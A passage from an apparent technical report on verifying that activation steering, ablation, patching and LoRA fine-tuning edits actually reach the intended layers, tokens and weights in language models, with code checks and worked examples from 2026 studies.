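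Even a hook that runs inside vLLM can edit the wrong tensor. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steers reasoning models to spend less time rechecking their work, by adding a fixed vector at paragraph breaks. Vitenko notes that vLLM keeps the hidden state and the residual as separate tensors, and that the full residual stream is their sum. In the usual Llama-style layer, the hidden state $m$ is the newest result, and the residual $r$ is everything from before:

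$$h = m + r$$

Adding a fixed vector to $m$ alone is harmless, because the model later adds the two tensors together. Ablation is different. A hook that removes a set of directions $Q$ from $m$ alone produces

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}m$$

and leaves $QQ^{\top}r$ in place. If most of the stream along those directions came from earlier layers, the ablation removes very little.

Steering has the same problem when the dose depends on the size of the stream. Vitenko's hook adds a vector of length $\alpha\lVert h\rVert$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the full stream has length 100, and the hidden state alone has length 10. The hook should add a vector of length 20, but if it measured only the hidden state, it would add one of length 2, a tenth of the intended dose. Nadaf's results at weak doses suggest that an error of this size could easily turn a real effect into a null result.

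Vitenko avoided this by editing the sum, and audited the runs to confirm that the edits happened at the intended tokens. The main result is also hard to explain without a working hook. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the steered model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. In a later comparison, Vitenko ran the steered model and its baseline through the same steering code, which is good practice because two engines can give slightly different answers even without an intervention.

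### Measuring whether the edit arrived

The agent can distinguish most of these faults by measuring how often the hook runs, how much the next layer's input changes, and how much the logits change. It has to take these measurements in the copy of the model that generates the answers.

| Fault | Hook count | Change at the next layer | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook never runs (bypassed module, direct `forward` call, wrong copy) | Zero | Zero | Same as baseline |
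| Hook doesn't return its edited copy | As expected | Zero | Same as baseline |
| Old tuple hook, batch of eight | Expected calls, one eighth of the tokens | First sequence only | Differ for the first sequence only |
| vLLM hook takes its scale from the hidden state alone | As expected | Too small | Differ |

**Counting calls and tokens.** Two lines inside the hook, after the edit, are enough:

```python
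calls[layer_number] += 1
tokens[layer_number] += edited[..., 0].numel()
```

Nadaf's check for a count of zero catches only a hook that never ran. Comparing the numbers of runs and edited tokens with their expected values catches more errors. Suppose a model receives eight prompts of 50 tokens each and writes 100 new tokens per prompt. It normally processes all the prompts in one pass, which also produces the first new token, and then makes one pass for each of the other 99. A hook on one layer should therefore run 100 times and edit 50 + 99 = 149 tokens per sequence, or 1,192 in the batch. The old tuple hook also runs 100 times but edits only 149 tokens in total.

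A count of one would mean that the hook edited the prompt but none of the new tokens. A count of 200 would suggest that the agent attached the hook twice, perhaps by rerunning a notebook cell, and doubled the strength of the edit. Keeping a separate count for each layer prevents extra runs in one layer from hiding a missing hook in another.

Some hooks should edit only certain tokens. Vitenko's hook for the smallest model starts at the 256th generated token and acts only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning, so a short answer may have no edits even when the hook works. The agent should count edits rather than calls to the hook, and compare that count with the number of eligible breaks in the saved text.

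The count can be too low when a CUDA graph is in use. The counter is Python code, and replaying the graph doesn't run Python, so a working intervention may appear to have run only once. In that case the other two measurements are more reliable.

**Measuring the change.** A forward pre-hook runs just before a module and receives its inputs. Placed on the next layer, it records what actually arrived:

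```python
arrived = []

def record(module, inputs):
    arrived.append(inputs[0].detach().clone())

model.model.layers[21].register_forward_pre_hook(record)

with torch.no_grad():
    model(**batch)                                   # baseline
    handle = model.model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(steer)
    model(**batch)                                   # steering

change = (arrived[1] - arrived[0]).float().norm(dim=-1)
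```

The result has one number for each token in each sequence. If the hook adds a vector of length 20, every number should be 20, apart from small rounding errors. The test uses one pass over fixed text because the two conditions can produce different words once the model starts writing, and their activations are then no longer comparable.

For an ablation, the expected change depends on how much of the stream lies along the removed directions. The agent can instead project the recorded values onto those directions and check that the results are close to zero.

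Transformers can also return the residual stream after each layer, through the `output_hidden_states` option, but these values can make a working edit look as if it had no effect. Before Cyrilvallez's February 2026 change, the library collected them by temporarily replacing each module's `forward` method. Hooks run after `forward`, so the value collected for layer 20 could be the one from before the edit. The new version collects the values with its own hooks, which it installs the first time a program requests them. If a script records the baseline before attaching its steering hook, the library's hook runs first and still stores the unedited value. Recording the input to layer 21 avoids this problem.

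In vLLM, the agent can't simply attach the same pre-hook. vLLM's *extract hidden states* shows how to save the hidden states of chosen layers to a file while the engine generates a token. Saving the hidden states of a layer after the edited one, with and without steering, would be a similar test.

**Comparing logits for every item.** The last measurement shows whether the change survives to the end of the model. Again the agent runs the same batch with and without the hook, then takes the largest difference for each sequence:

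```python
gap = (steered_logits - baseline_logits).abs().amax(dim=(1, 2))
print(gap)
# tensor([3.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0])
```

These invented numbers illustrate the effect of the old tuple hook. A test that took the largest difference over the whole batch would get 3.1 and pass, and a test with a single prompt would also pass. The test therefore needs to use the real experiment's batch size and give a separate result for each sequence.

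The differences for unsteered sequences may not be exactly zero, since some GPU operations give slightly different results each time. The agent can measure this variation by running the baseline twice, and each steered sequence should differ from the baseline by clearly more. If shorter sequences are padded, the agent should exclude the padded positions from the comparison.

An engine may not return all its logits, but vLLM can return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Researchers can run the same test with little compute, in the engine that will generate the answers, by requesting one token per question with and without steering and comparing the log-probabilities. A hook on the wrong layer would still pass, because it changes the logits too.

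## Checking that an edit lands at the right layer, position and time

A hook can run on every pass and change the logits even if it edits layer 21 instead of layer 20, or a padding token instead of the last word of a question. This mistake may hide a real effect or create a false one, depending on the later computations that use the edited values.

### What an edit can change

The formula for the residual stream at the start of the report left out token positions. Let $h_\ell^t$ be the stream entering layer $\ell$ at position $t$, with layers numbered from zero as in PyTorch:

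$$h_{\ell+1}^t = h_\ell^t + f_\ell(h_\ell^1, \dots, h_\ell^t)$$

Attention in these models is causal, which means that a token reads itself and earlier tokens but never later ones. Adding up all $L$ layers gives the final state:

$$h_L^t = h_0^t + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell(h_\ell^1, \dots, h_\ell^t)$$

Here $h_0^t$ is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token before the first layer.

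Suppose a hook adds a vector to the output of layer $\ell$ at position $t$. The running sum carries the vector forward at that position, and later layers may respond to it. Later positions can change only when their attention reads position $t$, which first happens in layer $\ell+1$. Earlier positions never read it. In a 28-layer model with a 50-token prompt, an edit to the output of layer 20 at position 30 can change the following:

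| | Positions 1–29 | Position 30 | Positions 31–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to layers 0–20 | Same | Same | Same |
| Input to layer 21 | Same | Changed | Same |
| Input to layers 22–27 | Same | Changed | Changed |

The model's next word comes from the logits at position 50. The edit can affect those logits only through the attention in layers 21 to 27, so an edit at a later layer has fewer layers left to carry it to position 50. If the hook edits the output of layer 27 at position 30, no layers remain, and the answer is identical to the baseline's at any dose.

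The logit comparison in the previous section would miss this no-op, because it took the largest difference over all positions. The logits at position 30 do change, but they predict the 31st token, which is already in the prompt, so the program doesn't use them. The agent should compare logits only at the position used to choose the next word.

The last layer's output at position 50 completely determines the logits at that position. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes to match the first run's. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves out the last layer because patching the answer token there is close to reading out the other run's logits.

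An edit may not change the answer even when its effects can reach the output. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the activations at the name from some layer onwards and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the correct answer. For most facts, that layer was in the early or middle part of the model. Removing what later layers add at the name would therefore probably not change the answer, even in a model that depends heavily on the name. Overwriting the whole state at the name in those layers could still change it, because later tokens continue to attend to that state.

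### Layer numbers that differ by one

The `hidden_states` list that Transformers returns starts with the embeddings and then has one entry for the output of each layer, as Hugging Face's *Model outputs* confirms. A 28-layer model therefore returns 29 entries:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| `hidden_states[0]` | Embeddings |
| `hidden_states[20]` | Output of `layers[19]`, which is the input to `layers[20]` |
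| `hidden_states[21]` | Output of `layers[20]` |

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) states that the output of block 19 in a 28-layer model is `hidden_states[20]`. Some libraries use names that show whether an activation comes before or after a block. In TransformerLens, a library for studying activations, *Implementing activation steering* uses `hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after a block.

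An agent that computes a steering vector from `hidden_states[20]` and attaches its hook to the output of `layers[20]` is off by one layer. This may do little harm, because neighbouring layers share most of the running sum. The same mistake is worse in patching, because writing `hidden_states[20]` over the output of `layers[20]` deletes everything that layer 20 added.

The last hidden-state entry needs a separate check because, as Hugging Face warns, some models normalise the final hidden state before returning it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that in the Pythia models this entry comes after the final normalisation, while a hook on the last layer edits the residual stream before that normalisation. Jiang dropped one comparison at that layer because it had measured one tensor and edited the other.

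Jiang also worked with Mamba, a type of model that carries a running state along the text instead of using attention. A Mamba block returns its output and the residual separately, much as vLLM does, so an experimenter who saves only the residual gets the stream from one block earlier. The saved tensor differed from the true stream by 31% in the middle of the model and by more than 90% at either end. Jiang avoided both problems by using the same hook code to read and to edit.

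### Trying more than one layer

Even when the layers are numbered correctly, the agent still has to choose which one to edit. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) tried to shift models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. It steered at layer 15 in every model without searching for a better one. Layer 15 is just past the middle of the shallowest model (28 layers) but only about a third of the way through the deepest (42 layers). Neither method of building the steering vectors shifted any moral foundation in isolation. That result applies only to layer 15, and the vectors may also have been poor, because each came from one pair of sentences.

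Editing at a fixed fraction of a model's depth isn't reliable either. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask for clarification when a request is already clear. Across five model families, the layer where an edit could reverse this decision ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the model.

Steering can also work differently at adjacent layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of a mathematics model worked less well than those for neighbouring layers. The normalisation at the start of layer 25 limited the vector from layer 24, and inserting the vector after that step closed the gap. An off-by-one error that moved an edit from layer 25 to layer 24 would have made steering look weaker. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a small network in which steering at the wrong layer even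 pushes the output away from the target behaviour, though this mathematical example doesn't show how often that happens in language models.

Researchers often choose a layer with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from the activations. Jiang's results are a good reason not to rely on this. On a task that required tracking nested brackets, a probe on a pretrained Mamba model was most accurate at layer 23 (99.0%). Removing the probe's direction there lowered the model's accuracy by 0.67 percentage points, but the same kind of ablation at layer 19 lowered it by 46.3 points. An agent that tested only the layer with the best probe would have reported almost no effect.

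The remedy is to repeat the edit at every layer on a small sample. If the relevant token is also uncertain, the agent can patch each combination of layer and position separately, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) did. This takes 1,400 runs for a 50-token prompt and 28 layers, but each run needs only the logits for one token.

When a sweep tests many layers, one may look impressive by chance. To guard against this, Zavattari and colleagues chose the layer and dose using training examples, then tested them once on new examples.

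### Editing the intended token

Position errors are easy to make because prompts in a batch have different lengths. The program fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. If it pads on the right, this line edits a padding token in every sequence except the longest:

```python
hidden[:, -1] += dose * direction
```

When a batch is padded on the right, a hook that adds a steering vector at the last position edits padding in every prompt shorter than the longest. No real token attends to that padding, so in a batch of eight prompts with different lengths, seven get no steering. Padding on the left fixes this but breaks any hook that uses a fixed index from the start, because position 10 then falls on a different word in each prompt.

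Slices can fail silently too. Once the model is generating text, each forward pass normally processes a single token. `hidden[:, 10]` would then raise an error, but the slice in `hidden[:, 10:12] += dose * direction` would be empty, so the line would run without changing anything.

The agent can also make this mistake when computing the vector. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) built steering vectors from the difference between test-like and ordinary prompts. Reading activations at fixed indices often captured padding or the end-of-sequence token, so the paper instead read them at the closing parenthesis of the selected answer, adjusting the index for each model. If the vector had been computed from the wrong tokens, a correctly placed steering hook would still have added a nearly meaningless vector.

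Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also cause an experiment to read the wrong token. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) measured how strongly models preferred a correct one-token answer over an incorrect one. Qwen2 1.5B's tokenizer split several answers into pieces, so the experiment's code read the wrong piece. The measured preference was 0.50, meaning no preference, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model is too small to tell the answers apart. Marín set the result aside as a probable artefact.

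Printing the token at each edited position catches most of these mistakes:

```python
for ids, t in zip(batch["input_ids"], positions):
    print(repr(tokenizer.decode(ids[t])))
```

An odd-looking token can be the right one to edit. Zavattari and colleagues deliberately edited the last formatting token of the prompt because the model's decision becomes fixed there.

### Before or after the model chooses its answer

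Prefill is the model's single pass over the prompt. In every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The program stores both in a cache. Later passes, called decoding, process only the newest token and read the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache. A model using a cache therefore outputs only the last position, as Hugging Face's documentation notes.

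The logits for the first new word come from the last prompt token, at the end of prefill. A hook that edits only generated tokens begins one pass too late to affect that word:

```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    if output.shape[1] == 1:          # decoding only
        output = output + dose * direction
    return output
```

This hook cannot change the score on a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers. If the program lets the model continue after the letter, the hook runs and may change the later text, but the model has already chosen the letter. The hook might still have a large effect on essays, so an agent that checks it on free text and then measures it on multiple-choice questions could easily conclude that the behaviour changed without affecting accuracy.

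Steering only the last prompt token can be enough to change even a long answer. In an example from *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), steering that token made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. Across four models and five tasks, steering that token alone, or five tokens starting with it, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. The effect may persist through the cached keys and values or through the words already written, and the experiments don't separate the two. In experiments by Zavattari and colleagues, edits at the last prompt token turned 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions into correct actions. Edits along random directions did so in at most one of 74 cases.

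Restricting steering to one position also changes the dose. Zhu and Zhu derive an approximate conversion for the output of one attention head. If steering a set of positions $S$ uses strength $\lambda$, matching it from position $j$ alone needs

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$. With equal attention to 128 positions, a strength of 0.1 at each would become 12.8 at one. This matches the head's output, and the best dose for behaviour may be different. But keeping the dose at 0.1 after cutting the steering to one token could well produce a null result.

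Some experiments need the opposite restriction and must edit only during prefill. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, studied instructions that Qwen3 models followed only with written reasoning switched on, or only with it off. For each instruction, Senthil Kumar copied prompt activations from the run that followed it into the run that didn't, then let the model answer again. The hook ran on every pass but edited only passes with more than one token. Without that condition, it would have overwritten the activations of every generated token with stored prompt activations. For a 500-token answer, such a hook should run 500 times and edit once, so the agent needs separate counts for prefill and decoding.

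The timing was right in this experiment, but the patch may have changed almost nothing. The prompt with reasoning off is the same as the one with reasoning on, except for an empty reasoning block at the end. The patch covered only the positions that the two prompts share. Because attention is causal, the block at the end cannot influence those positions, so the activations the hook inserted should equal the ones they replaced, apart from rounding.

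Yet on average the patches turned between 14% and 58% of failures into passes, depending on the model and type of instruction. The rates hardly depended on what Senthil Kumar patched. For one group of instructions in the 4-billion-parameter model, the rates were 58.3% for attention, 58.6% for the other main part of the layer and 58.8% for the whole layer. When any patch rescued an item, more than three quarters of the patches tried on that item did. This looks more like a difference that affected all the reruns, such as rounding that changed a long answer, than information stored at a particular place. Senthil Kumar doesn't report a rerun in which the model received its own activations, which would have measured how many failures disappear without an intervention.

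Testing for more than one token is also less reliable in an inference engine, which may split a long prompt into chunks. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) had to modify the SGLang engine to collect the hidden states from every chunk. A patching hook that treats each chunk as a whole prompt could write the first chunk's activations over the second. Some engines also reuse cached keys and values when two prompts begin with the same text, so a steered run that follows the baseline may never process the shared part of its prompt.

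### Edits that remove almost nothing

An ablation can run at the right place and time and still have very little to remove. For a single direction $q$ of length one, the earlier ablation formula becomes

$$h' = h - (q \cdot h)\,q$$

so the edit moves the activation by exactly $|q \cdot h|$. Take $h = (3.1, 4, 12)$, which has a length of about 13.0:

| Direction $q$ | $q \cdot h$ | Activation afterwards |
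|---|---|---|
| $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | $1.86 + 3.20 = 5.06$ | $(0.064, -0.048, 12)$ |
| $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ | $2.48 - 2.40 = 0.08$ | $(3.036, 4.048, 12)$ |

The second ablation moves the activation by 0.6% of its length. Checking that $q \cdot h'$ is zero doesn't reveal the problem, because $q \cdot h$ was already almost zero. The agent should also record the projection before the edit.

A useful comparison is the activation's projection onto a random direction. In $d$ dimensions, this is typically about $\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, or 1.4% of the activation's length when $d$ is 5,120. Nadaf's random ablations were a weak control because they removed so little of the activation.

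Jiang tested a pretrained Mamba model that had learned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Ablating the probe's direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but the activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the small drop wasn't strong evidence that the model didn't use the information. When Jiang removed up to 256 directions that carried the information, the model lost 89% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 1.3% for an equal number of random directions.

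The weak direction came from a common step in training probes. Jiang had rescaled every coordinate to have the same spread, and converting the direction back to the original scale gave extra weight to coordinates that hardly varied. Jiang now treats an ablation as uninterpretable unless the activations vary at least three times as much along the ablated direction as along a random one.

Removing a large projection may leave the information intact. Suppose a model stores the same number $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. Ablating the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate. Jiang trained new probes after each ablation, and they recovered the original accuracy in nearly every case. A null result from ablating one direction therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't need the information.

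Steering can also fail to take effect because the vector is too small. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tried to correct a model that said 9.11 was bigger than 9.8. It computed steering values for eight neurons from the difference between correct and incorrect runs, but most of the neurons behaved almost identically in both. It highlights two of the values, 0.064 and 0.113, and calls the second too small to be effective. Steering never fixed the error, even with the values multiplied by up to ten. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the error cannot be separated from correct decimal processing. A simpler explanation is that the edits were too small, or that the two runs differed somewhere other than these neurons.

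### A misplaced patch with a large effect

Marín's patching experiment shows how a placement error can look like a strong positive result. Marín ran each question once with a correct one-token answer and once with an incorrect one, then copied the input to a single layer from the correct run into the incorrect run. The measure was recovery:

$$r = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{incorrect}}}{z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{incorrect}}}$$

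Here $z$ is the logit of the correct token in each run. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the correct run's logit.

In LLaMA-2 13B, average recovery was about zero at every depth. Mistral 7B averaged 0.32 on one group of questions, with a standard deviation of 0.96. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1.0 or more at every depth and 1.38 on control questions. Taken at face value, the StableLM-2 results would mean that patching any layer restores the right answer.

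Marín concluded that the source states were misaligned. The program matched saved activations to layers correctly for models that keep their layers in `model.model.layers`, but Marín reports that StableLM-2 keeps them elsewhere. Each patch therefore inserted information from near the end of the model, whatever layer it was supposed to test. Marín excluded StableLM-2 and limited the null result to the other two models.

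Part of this diagnosis is doubtful. By Marín's description, the two runs differ only in their last token, so their activations are the same at all earlier positions. Copying the last token's complete state at any layer should therefore reproduce the correct run from there on, with a recovery of exactly 1.0 even at the first layer. A uniform 1.0 would not indicate a fault, although the 1.38 does. The averages near zero in LLaMA-2 13B are harder to explain and may mean that the patch missed the last token, so Marín's null result needs checking as much as the excluded effect does.

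### Patches with a known result

The table of what an edit can change also works as a test. The agent extends the earlier measurement at the next layer to the input of every layer:

```python
for number in range(len(model.model.layers)):
    change = (edited[number] - baseline[number]).float().norm(dim=-1)
    print(number, (change > tolerance).nonzero())
```

An edit to the output of layer 20 at position 30 should first appear in the input to layer 21, and only at position 30. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) tested a similar method by planting faults in a five-layer model. A fault at layer 3 changed layers 3 and 4, and one at layer 1 changed layers 1 to 4, so the first layer to change was the source of the fault each time.

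For patching, the agent should also **patch a run with its own activations**. The logits should stay the same, apart from the small variation between ordinary runs. If the source states come from another layer or position, the logits will usually change. This test would probably have exposed the misalignment that Marín describes. In Senthil Kumar's experiment, it would have shown how often a failed answer passes on a rerun.

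A patch that never runs also leaves the logits unchanged, so the agent needs a second test in which the patch must have an effect. The agent takes two prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, and replaces the activations at every position in one layer with those from the other prompt's run. All later layers then receive the same input as in that run, so recovery should be 1.0. Jiang used a smaller version, patching only the answer position at the last layer, and got the expected 1.000.

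| Fault | Own activations | Every position from the other run |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | Recovery of 1.0 |
| Patch never takes effect | No change | Recovery of 0 |
| Source states from the wrong layer | Logits change | Usually not 1.0 |
| Positions shifted by one | Logits change | Usually not 1.0 |
| Only the first sequence in the batch patched | No change | 1.0 for the first sequence, 0 for the others |

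The expected recovery of 1.0 applies only to the first new token. Later tokens can differ even when the patch is correct, because the cache still holds the original prompt's keys and values for layers before the patch. Both tests also pass if the real experiment consistently patches the wrong token, such as the one before the name, so the agent still has to print the token being patched.

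## Checking that training changes the weights the model uses

A hook changes activations while the model runs. Fine-tuning changes the stored weights beforehand, so the edit has further to travel before anyone measures it. Suppose an agent fine-tunes a model on 2,000 examples of honest answers to see whether it admits ignorance more often. The core of the training program is short:

```python
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters(), lr=1e-5)

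for batch in data:
    loss = model(**batch).loss      # error on this batch
    loss.backward()                 # computes the gradients
    optimizer.step()                # changes the weights
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased. The optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. The training program then saves the weights, and a second program, often an inference engine, loads them and runs the model on the test questions.

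| Step | How the update gets lost |
|---|---|
| Loss to gradient | Something disconnects the weights from the loss |
| Gradient to optimizer | The weights are frozen, or the optimizer never received them |
| Optimizer to stored weight | Rounding removes the change |
| Stored weight to evaluated model | The evaluation loads the wrong file, or the engine keeps an old copy |

### A gradient that stops partway

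PyTorch records each operation on the way to the loss so that it can work backwards through them. Code inside `torch.no_grad()` isn't recorded, and `.detach()` cuts a tensor off from its history. If this disconnects every trainable weight, `loss.backward()` normally raises an error. If it disconnects only some, training continues:

```python
penalty = overconfidence(logits).item()
loss = answer_loss + 0.5 * penalty
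```

Here `.item()` turns the penalty into an ordinary number. That number still adds to the logged loss, but it has no gradient, so the run trains exactly as it would without a penalty. The logged penalty may even fall, because training on the answers can itself reduce overconfidence.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) describe a case where one argument removed every gradient they needed. They studied Huginn, a model with two opening layers, four middle layers that run repeatedly (16 times in their experiments), and two closing layers. They wanted its Jacobians, matrices that give the rate at which each number in a later activation changes with each number in an earlier one.

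Huginn's code divides the repetitions into a phase without gradients and a phase with them. If the caller passes the number of repetitions as a single number, they all run without gradients. Every Jacobian through the repeated layers is then exactly zero, and the code raises no error. Passing the pair `(0, r)` runs all `r` repetitions with gradients.

If the zeros were correct, the early activations would have no influence on the later ones. A real influence can be tiny, but it is very unlikely to be exactly zero for every pair of numbers. Wang and Reid's smoke test now requires a non-zero Jacobian at every repetition. They were only measuring the model, but a training program that made the same call would probably leave the repeated layers unchanged. The loss might still fall, because the closing layers could learn.

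### Weights the optimizer never updates

An optimizer changes only the parameters it received when the program created it. An agent that unfreezes a layer afterwards may therefore get gradients for that layer without any updates:

```python
params = [p for p in model.parameters() if p.requires_grad]
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(params, lr=1e-5)
model.model.layers[-1].requires_grad_(True)     # too late
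```

The opposite mistake affects experiments that freeze part of a model to see what it contributed. `layer.requires_grad_(False)` freezes a layer, while `layer.requires_grad = False` only adds an unused attribute to the module, so the layer's weights keep training.

With LoRA, the experimenter chooses which weight matrices get adapters, and it is easy to miss most of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The experts usually hold most of the weights. This common setting for PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, looks as if it would cover them:

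```python
config = LoraConfig(target_modules="all-linear")
```

According to Hugging Face's *LoRA*, many mixture-of-experts models in Transformers store their experts as plain parameters instead of linear modules. PEFT normally adds LoRA by replacing a module's `forward` method, and a plain parameter doesn't have one. The experimenter has to name these weights separately:

```python
config = LoraConfig(
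    target_modules=["q_proj", "v_proj"],
    target_parameters=["mlp.experts.gate_up_proj",
                       "mlp.experts.down_proj"])
```

Without PEFT's `target_parameters`, the adapters train the attention matrices but miss the experts. The loss can still fall even though the intervention is only partial. VeOmni's *LoRA Fine-Tuning* describes a training framework that automatically maps the usual names of feed-forward matrices to the expert parameters, so an agent that moves a working configuration from VeOmni to PEFT could leave the experts untrained.

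PEFT's *Method comparison*, a small comparison by the library's developers, suggests that the choice of which matrices to adapt matters. Adapters on the attention matrices of an ordinary model reached a test accuracy of 48.2%, and adapters on the feed-forward matrices with about the same number of parameters did better. The comparison doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, but a weak result from attention adapters may not apply to fine-tuning in general.

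NVIDIA's *LoRA Fine-Tuning* documents an option to adapt the feed-forward part of each block. The option has no effect on models without the expected structure.

PEFT can print the number of trainable parameters, which is 667,493 out of 86,543,818 (0.77%) in an example from Hugging Face's documentation. The total can look plausible even when the adapters are in the wrong place, so the agent should also print the name of every adapted matrix and count the matrices by type.

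### Adapters on matrices that the model bypasses

Sometimes the adapters are attached to the requested matrices, but the model no longer uses those matrices. The example from Jahan and colleagues at the start of the report is issue 11903 in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation.

An attention module multiplies its input by three matrices to get queries, keys and values. (An attention score comes from comparing a query with a key.) Diffusers can fuse the three into one larger matrix, which is faster. Hugging Face's code copies the weights of `to_q`, `to_k` and `to_v` into a new module called `to_qkv`, and leaves the original modules where they are. The forward pass then has to switch to the new module. An edit by cbensimon to the attention code for an image model called Flux shows how small the switch is:

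```python
# before
query = attn.to_q(hidden_states)
key   = attn.to_k(hidden_states)
value = attn.to_v(hidden_states)

# after
qkv = attn.to_qkv(hidden_states)
```

PEFT can still find `to_q` by name and attach an adapter to it. But the model no longer calls `to_q`, so the adapter has no effect on the output, like the earlier hook on `out_proj`.

Jahan and colleagues report that the loss decreased even though the model's behaviour stayed the same. The bypassed adapters can't have lowered the loss, because the loss doesn't depend on them. If they had been the only trainable weights, `loss.backward()` would normally have raised an error.

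The loss may have fallen by chance. An image model of this kind learns by removing random noise from pictures, and its loss depends heavily on how much noise each picture gets, so the average can drift down over a short run. Other trainable weights could also have lowered the loss, though the model should then have changed at least slightly. Or the program may have fused the matrices after training instead of before. The account doesn't establish which of these happened.

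The order matters because fusing copies the weights only once:

| Order of operations | Result |
|---|---|
| Fuse, then train adapters on `to_q`, `to_k` and `to_v` | The adapters get no gradient, and the model stays the same |
| Train the adapters, then fuse | The loss falls, but `to_qkv` contains only the frozen base weights |
| Train the adapters, merge them into the base weights, then fuse | The model includes the training |
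| Fuse, train `to_qkv` itself, then unfuse | The loss falls, but unfusing deletes the trained matrix |

In the second row, the fusing code copies the adapted module's `weight`, which in PEFT is the frozen matrix without the adapter's product. In the last row, Hugging Face's code deletes `to_qkv` without copying its weights back.

### Why an untrained adapter changes nothing

PEFT multiplies an adapter's product $BA$ by a scale $s$, so the adapted matrix is

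$$W' = W + sBA$$

By default, PEFT fills $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The product $BA$ is therefore zero, and the adapted model gives the same output as the base model until training changes $B$. This is a sensible way to start training, but it means that the model still produces normal output if the adapter never trained or never loaded.

The zeros also affect the first gradients. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss for the whole matrix $W'$. Then

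$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = s\,GA^{\top} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = s\,B^{\top}G$$

While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first step changes only $B$, except that weight decay may slightly shrink $A$. A check that requires a nonzero gradient in every adapter matrix would fail on the first step of a working run, so it should start at the second step.

To test whether the adapters are connected, the agent can create them with `init_lora_weights=False`. PEFT then fills $B$ with random numbers too, so the adapters should change the logits immediately. If they don't, the model is bypassing them. In the Diffusers case, this test would have needed only one forward pass. Hugging Face recommends this setting only for debugging and testing.

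The agent should run the test separately for each type of target, because a random adapter on attention will change the output whether or not the experts have adapters.

### Filtering the gradient doesn't filter the update

Some experiments try to stop a model from learning in a particular direction by removing that direction from the gradient. This works with plain gradient descent, where the update is just a multiple of the gradient. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, and these optimizers rescale each weight's gradient separately:

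$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat{v}$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On the first step, $\hat{m}$ is the gradient $g$ and $\hat{v}$ is $g^2$, so each weight moves by about $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient.

Take two weights, a gradient of $(1, 0)$ and the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. The filter gives

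$$g' = g - (d \cdot g)\,d = (1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

This has no component along $d$, since $0.6 \times 0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.48 = 0$. Adam then stretches both numbers to about the same size:

| | Value | Component along $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | $(1, 0)$ | 0.6 |
| Filtered gradient | $(0.64, -0.48)$ | 0 |
| Adam's first step without the filter | $(1, 0)$ | 0.6 |
| Adam's first step with the filter | $(1, -1)$ | −0.2 |

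The optimizer subtracts $\eta$ times the step from the weights. The filter has reversed the movement along $d$ and cut it to a third, but a check that logs the filtered gradient would pass because the logged value would be zero.

The agent should filter the step instead. Removing the component along $d$ from the step $(1, -1)$ gives $(1.12, -0.84)$. The filter also has to come after AdamW's weight decay, because the decay moves the weights too. Nadaf's study filtered the update for this reason. With LoRA, the agent has to measure the change in the product $sBA$, because filtering $A$ and $B$ separately doesn't give the same result.

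The same rescaling also means that if an agent multiplies the loss by 0.1 to weaken the training, the change has almost no effect. Both $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ are multiplied by 0.1, so the factors cancel and Adam takes nearly the same steps. Lowering the learning rate does weaken the training, but it can cause a different problem.

### Updates that round to nothing

To save memory, many programs store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart:

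$$0.019897 \qquad 0.020020 \qquad 0.020142$$

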